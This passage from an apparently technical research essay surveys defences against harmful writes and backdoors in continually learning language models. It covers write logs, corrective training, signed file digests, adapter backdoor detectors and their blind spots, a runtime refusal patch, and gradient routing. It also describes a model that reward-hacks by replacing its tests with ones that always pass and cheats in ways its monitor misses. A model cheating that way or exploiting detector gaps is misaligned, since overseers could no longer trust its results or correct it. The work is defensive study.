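The operator could calculate this for every logged step that changed a slot the model reads when answering the question, then inspect the batches with the highest scores. This might find a post that gives the dose without using the drug's usual name. The score is a first-order estimate, and calculating it requires an input that produces the harmful behavior. If nobody has noticed a backdoor, the operator has neither its trigger nor a word to search for. The log also won't contain changes an attacker made directly to the model's files.

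### Correcting a write without knowing its slots

Without a log, the operator can train the model on text that states the right dose. Sparse memory finetuning suits this fairly well if it uses the original background counts, because the slots that hold the false fact still score highly when the model accesses them while processing the corrective text.

Removing a harmful write is difficult because the corrective training may not read every slot that holds it. Suppose a wrong dose is stored in 400 slots. A doctor's phrasing of the question reads 300 of them and a patient's phrasing reads 200, with 100 in common. Each slot adds 0.02 points to the wrong dose's score, so the doctor's question adds 6 points and the patient's adds 4. The operator trains on text that resembles the doctor's question until those 300 slots add nothing. The patient's question still reads 100 unchanged slots, which add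 2 points. If the right dose would otherwise lead by only 1 point, the patient still gets the wrong answer, even though the correction appears to work when tested with the doctor's question.

Training on a correction may not erase a harmful write, even if the model reads every affected slot during that training. A slot's gradient doesn't depend on what the slot holds, so some of the correction goes into other slots that the model reads for the same text, where it counteracts the harmful write without removing it. The gradient also nearly vanishes once the model assigns high probability to the right answer, so training leaves the rest of the write in place.

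Corrective text in many wordings should help, because Lin and colleagues found that paraphrases of a fact share a core set of slots. The operator should then test wordings that weren't in the training text and check how easily the model relearns the false dose.

If nobody knows what the harmful behavior is, the operator can only hope that training against another problem also removes it. This often happens in shared weights. Huang and colleagues found that training away one known backdoor usually disabled the others the model had learned with it. It would probably happen less with isolated slots, because training on one trigger changes only the slots that trigger reads, and a second backdoor in different slots would get no gradient. This is an inference, as no experiment has directly compared the two cases. The inference would fail if the backdoors depended on a shared part that was free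 to change, as Fogel and Cohen's small-model backdoor depended on its fusion weights.

### Checking the model's files

To defend against tampering, Fogel and Cohen offer a program that checks a model before loading it. The publisher signs a list containing a cryptographic digest of every file in the model, including any memory table distributed separately. A digest is a short string that changes if anything in the file changes. The program checks the signature, recalculates the digests and rejects the model if any file is missing, new or different.

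On the full Qwen3.8-Flash-Next model, the program accepted the clean version and rejected the attacked one, flagging exactly the six groups of weights that the attack had changed. A check of the memory table alone would have missed this attack because it changed none of the table's rows.

The method depends on a trusted original. It can't detect a backdoor that was already in the model when the publisher signed it, or one that an attacker inserts after loading. Fogel and Cohen also describe an attacker who compromises the pipeline that builds and signs the files. The check would pass that attacker's version if it carried the publisher's real signature.

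A model that keeps learning no longer matches its trusted original after the first update. If it learns 1,000 facts a day, the digest of its memory table changes 1,000 times a day. The operator could sign each new version, but would also be signing any harmful write it contains, such as a wrong dose.

One possible repair is to combine the check with the write log. The operator would sign the released model and every later log entry. Anyone could then rebuild the current table from the original and the logged changes, which would reveal any unlogged change. This would expose tampering with the files but not a harmful update learned from the forum post, because that update would have a valid log entry.

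### Scanning adapters

Adapters are easier to examine because each is a separate object that an operator can compare with others trained for the same job. Lelle tested two kinds of detector on 34 adapters for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, some of them poisoned.

The behavioral detector adds various phrases to malicious prompts and records how often each phrase makes the adapter accept the prompt. It looks for one phrase with an unusually strong effect and for a raised average acceptance rate across all phrases. The weight detector measures how unevenly the adapter's changes are spread over the weight matrices, since a backdoor tended to enlarge some of them more than others. It does this without running the model.

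Lelle reports the results as AUC, the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen poisoned adapter a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1.

| Detector and setting | AUC |
|---|---|
| Behavioral, some phrases resemble the trigger | 1.00 |
| Behavioral, no phrase resembles the trigger | about 0.92 |
| Weight, 1.5-billion-parameter model | 1.00 |
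| Weight, 7-billion-parameter model | 0.65 |

Even when no test phrase resembled the trigger, the behavioral detector caught 83 to 87 percent of the poisoned adapters and flagged no clean ones. In the smaller model, the weight detector caught every poisoned adapter that the behavioral detector missed. The behavioral detector's thresholds also worked on the larger model without adjustment.

The weight detector was far less portable. In the larger model, the random starting point of training affected the adapter's weights more than the number of poisoned examples did. That comparison included only four clean adapters, so the figure of 0.65 is rough. Thresholds also did not carry over between adapter sizes. The threshold for rank 16 caught no poisoned adapters at rank 8 and flagged every clean one at rank 32, but the detector worked again once Lelle set a new threshold for each rank.

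The behavioral detector's search for one standout phrase failed completely on a different trigger, made of common words, because the adapter responded to that particular combination of words and to none of the other categories of phrase in the test. A defender who doesn't know what the trigger might be could have the same problem.

Adapters that learn from individual users would be harder to scan than these. They differ in subject and length of training, so there is no obvious set of clean adapters for setting a threshold. The operator would also have to repeat the scan as the adapters changed. With a million users, a false-positive rate of 1 percent would flag 10,000 clean adapters in each scan, and a test on a few dozen adapters could easily fail to reveal such a rate. The detectors also look for triggers, and an adapter that has simply learned the wrong dose doesn't have one.

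### Suppressing the behavior with a runtime patch

An operator who suspects an adapter but wants to keep using it could try to suppress its harmful behavior. *LoRA-Patch* (Huo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) does this for backdoors that turn off refusals. The method assumes the operator trusts the base model.

1. They run harmful and harmless prompts through the base model and average its internal vectors for each group. The difference between the two averages is the model's refusal direction. They calculate one for each of the last eight layers.
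2. They do the same with the adapter loaded.
3. While the model is in use, they add a fixed vector to its internal state at each of those layers. Most of this vector is the base model's refusal direction. A smaller part adjusts for how the adapter has changed that direction.

They tested the patch on adapters trained to solve math problems, with 5 percent poisoned data and five kinds of backdoor. The figures are averages over the five backdoors.

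| Model | Attack success, no defense (%) | After clean finetuning (%) | With the patch (%) | Math accuracy without and with the patch (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 76.8 | 78.4 | 39.0 | 72.3, 70.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 73.7 | 72.7 | 40.2 | 70.6, 69.2 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 78.2 | 78.6 | 50.1 | 59.7, 57.4 |

The patch takes about 15 seconds to build and weakens the backdoors much more than clean finetuning, which barely affected them. Even with the patch, the triggers worked 39 to 50 percent of the time on average. The clean finetuning lasted less than a minute, so it is weak evidence of how months of later training would affect the backdoors.

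The patch is designed to mask the backdoor. It leaves the adapter's weights unchanged, so the backdoor returns to full strength if somebody loads the adapter without the patch. The patch also pushes the model toward refusal on every input, and accuracy on math problems wouldn't show whether the model now refuses harmless questions that sound dangerous. A patch built on refusals also has no obvious use against a false fact, because a question like "What is the maximum dose?" doesn't call for a refusal.

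### Noise and decay on idle slots

An operator who doesn't suspect any particular write could use noise or weight decay to weaken the contents of all slots that the model hasn't read for a long time. Noise shortened the life of the restricted backdoor in *Neurotoxin*, and weight decay steadily shrinks an unread write. Both would weaken a backdoor even if its trigger never appears in training.

Decay should work better than noise against a harmful write spread over many slots. Suppose a token reads n slots with equal weight, and the write added the same amount w to each, so their combined effect is w. Halving every slot halves this effect, whatever n is. Adding independent random noise of typical size σ to every slot changes the effect by only about σ/√n, because much of the noise averages out. With 100 slots, noise as large as the write would typically shift the effect by a tenth of w, and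 it would strengthen the harmful behavior as often as it weakened it.

Noise and decay would also damage useful facts that rarely come up, such as the treatment for an uncommon poisoning.

A write log could limit the damage. The operator could decay only what training has added since release, by shrinking each slot toward its value in the released model instead of toward zero. Knowledge from before release would then be safe, though new facts on rare subjects would still fade. The operator could also periodically rehearse a set of checked facts, which would restore those facts while unchecked material decayed. In effect, the operator would keep only new knowledge that somebody has checked, and checking it may take more work than the operator hoped to save by letting the model learn on its own.

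### Planning for deletion before training

Several researchers have tried to put unwanted knowledge in a known place from the start, so that they can delete it later. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) introduced the main technique in *Gradient Routing*. They add spare neurons to a network, update mainly those neurons when training on examples of the unwanted material, and delete them afterwards.

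Routing has an advantage over leaving labeled unwanted examples out of the training data because labels are never complete. With routing, related material that nobody labeled also collects in the chosen place, an effect Cloud and colleagues call absorption. In one test, they made a language model learn the word "California" through a single internal dimension. Words such as "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento" became associated with the same dimension, although the researchers had routed none of them.

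Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, measured how complete such a deletion is. They trained a 254-million-parameter model on Wikipedia and tried to confine its knowledge of biology to one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 feedforward units in each block. On articles labeled as biology, they updated only those parts. On a tenth of the other articles, they switched those parts off so that the model learned to work without them, and on the rest they trained the whole model. After training, they set the biology parts to zero.

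They then trained each model on biology again and counted the steps until it predicted biology text as well as a model that had never lost the knowledge.

| How the model lost its knowledge of biology | Steps to relearn it | Biology tokens needed (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| Unlearning applied after training (a method called RMU) | 50 | 13 |
| Leaving out biology articles | 325 | 85 |
| Leaving out biology and related subjects | 350 | 92 |
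| Routing, then deletion | 350 | 92 |

By this test, the model with the deleted parts had about as little knowledge of biology as one never trained on the articles. RMU seems mainly to have masked the knowledge. Cloud and colleagues suggest that removal after ordinary training so often fails in this way because it is very hard to identify afterwards exactly which parts of a network a skill depends on.

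Shilov and colleagues also measured how much unlabeled material leaks into the rest of the model. They trained a 64-million-parameter model on English and Spanish stories, leaving 20 percent of the Spanish text (144 million tokens) unlabeled. After deletion, the model was as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, or 0.7 percent of the unlabeled amount. Larger models leaked less, but even the largest in this comparison was tiny. The biology model needed 5 to 6 percent more computation to reach the same general performance.

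*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe et al., 2026) extended the approach to several removable modules in one model and to models with up to 5 billion parameters. It measured knowledge as the share of ordinary training needed to reach the same performance. A small model trained on children's stories scored 0.99 on a story type whose module was on and 0.61 on another whose module was off. A model never trained on that second type scored 0.65 on it, so 0.61 is about as low as one can expect when the remaining stories are so similar.

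In an 800-million-parameter model, Roland and colleagues used modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. They report that removing modules resisted relearning about as well as filtering the data, and much better than unlearning after training. Their relearning test used only about half a million tokens, and they expect that more data would partly restore the knowledge even in models trained on filtered data. According to a LessWrong page about the method, GRAM, the work is preliminary and Anthropic hasn't applied it to its production models. The page's title also raises the question of whether GRAM remains useful when models can learn continually and work out the missing knowledge again. The concern is reasonable because deleting a module doesn't prevent a model from learning the same thing from the next batch of data.

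These studies removed knowledge that the researchers had chosen in advance. A method called GRAFT comes closer to removing a harmful write that nobody planned. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) used it against reward hacking, in which a model earns its training reward by cheating. They gave number puzzles to an 8-billion-parameter model, which answered with a program and a test of that program. The model could cheat by replacing the test with one that always passes, or in subtler ways. An automatic monitor caught only the first kind of cheating.

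The model had two new adapters, one to keep and one to discard. When the monitor flagged an answer, training updated only the adapter to be discarded; otherwise, it updated both. The model was also trained on separate programming problems with only the adapter to be kept switched on.

| Training method | Cheating afterwards |
|---|---|
| Penalty for flagged answers | About 26%, all of a kind the monitor misses |
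| Two adapters, no routing, one discarded | About 22% |
| GRAFT, before discarding the adapter | Up to 38% |
| GRAFT, after discarding it | Nearly zero |

When cheating was made impossible, the final model also solved about 16 percentage points more of the puzzles than the starting model. The subtler forms of cheating never became established, probably because the obvious one already earned the reward. The result therefore doesn't show that the discarded adapter absorbed cheating that the monitor had missed. Ward and colleagues call their evidence for absorption weak, but Shilov and colleagues found clearer signs of it in their language experiment.

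A second test used a 32-billion-parameter model and recorded coding sessions, half of which contained cheating. The researchers labeled only a fifth of the cheating sessions. When prompted to cheat, the GRAFT-trained model cheated on none of 99 tasks, compared with about 30 percent for a model trained only on honest sessions. Without such a prompt, nearly every method had a low cheating rate, and GRAFT had no clear advantage. The researchers trained each model only once. Their main experiments measure behavior right after removal, so they don't show how quickly further training would bring the cheating back.

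With GRAFT, some useful learning can end up in the discarded adapter, and on several tasks the final model performed worse than one trained with a simple penalty. Removal can also fail if the cheating the monitor catches differs too much from the cheating it misses.

The same idea could work for memory slots. An operator could reserve 100,000 of a million slots for anything learned from unverified sources, and clear them if those sources turned out to be unreliable. At 500 slots per fact, the reserved slots would hold only about 200 facts before new ones had to share slots with old ones. Clearing them would also delete whatever the model had learned correctly from the same sources. The operator also has to judge each source before training. If the wrong dose came from a misprint in an official leaflet, it would go into the trusted slots, and the operator would need the write log to remove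 it.
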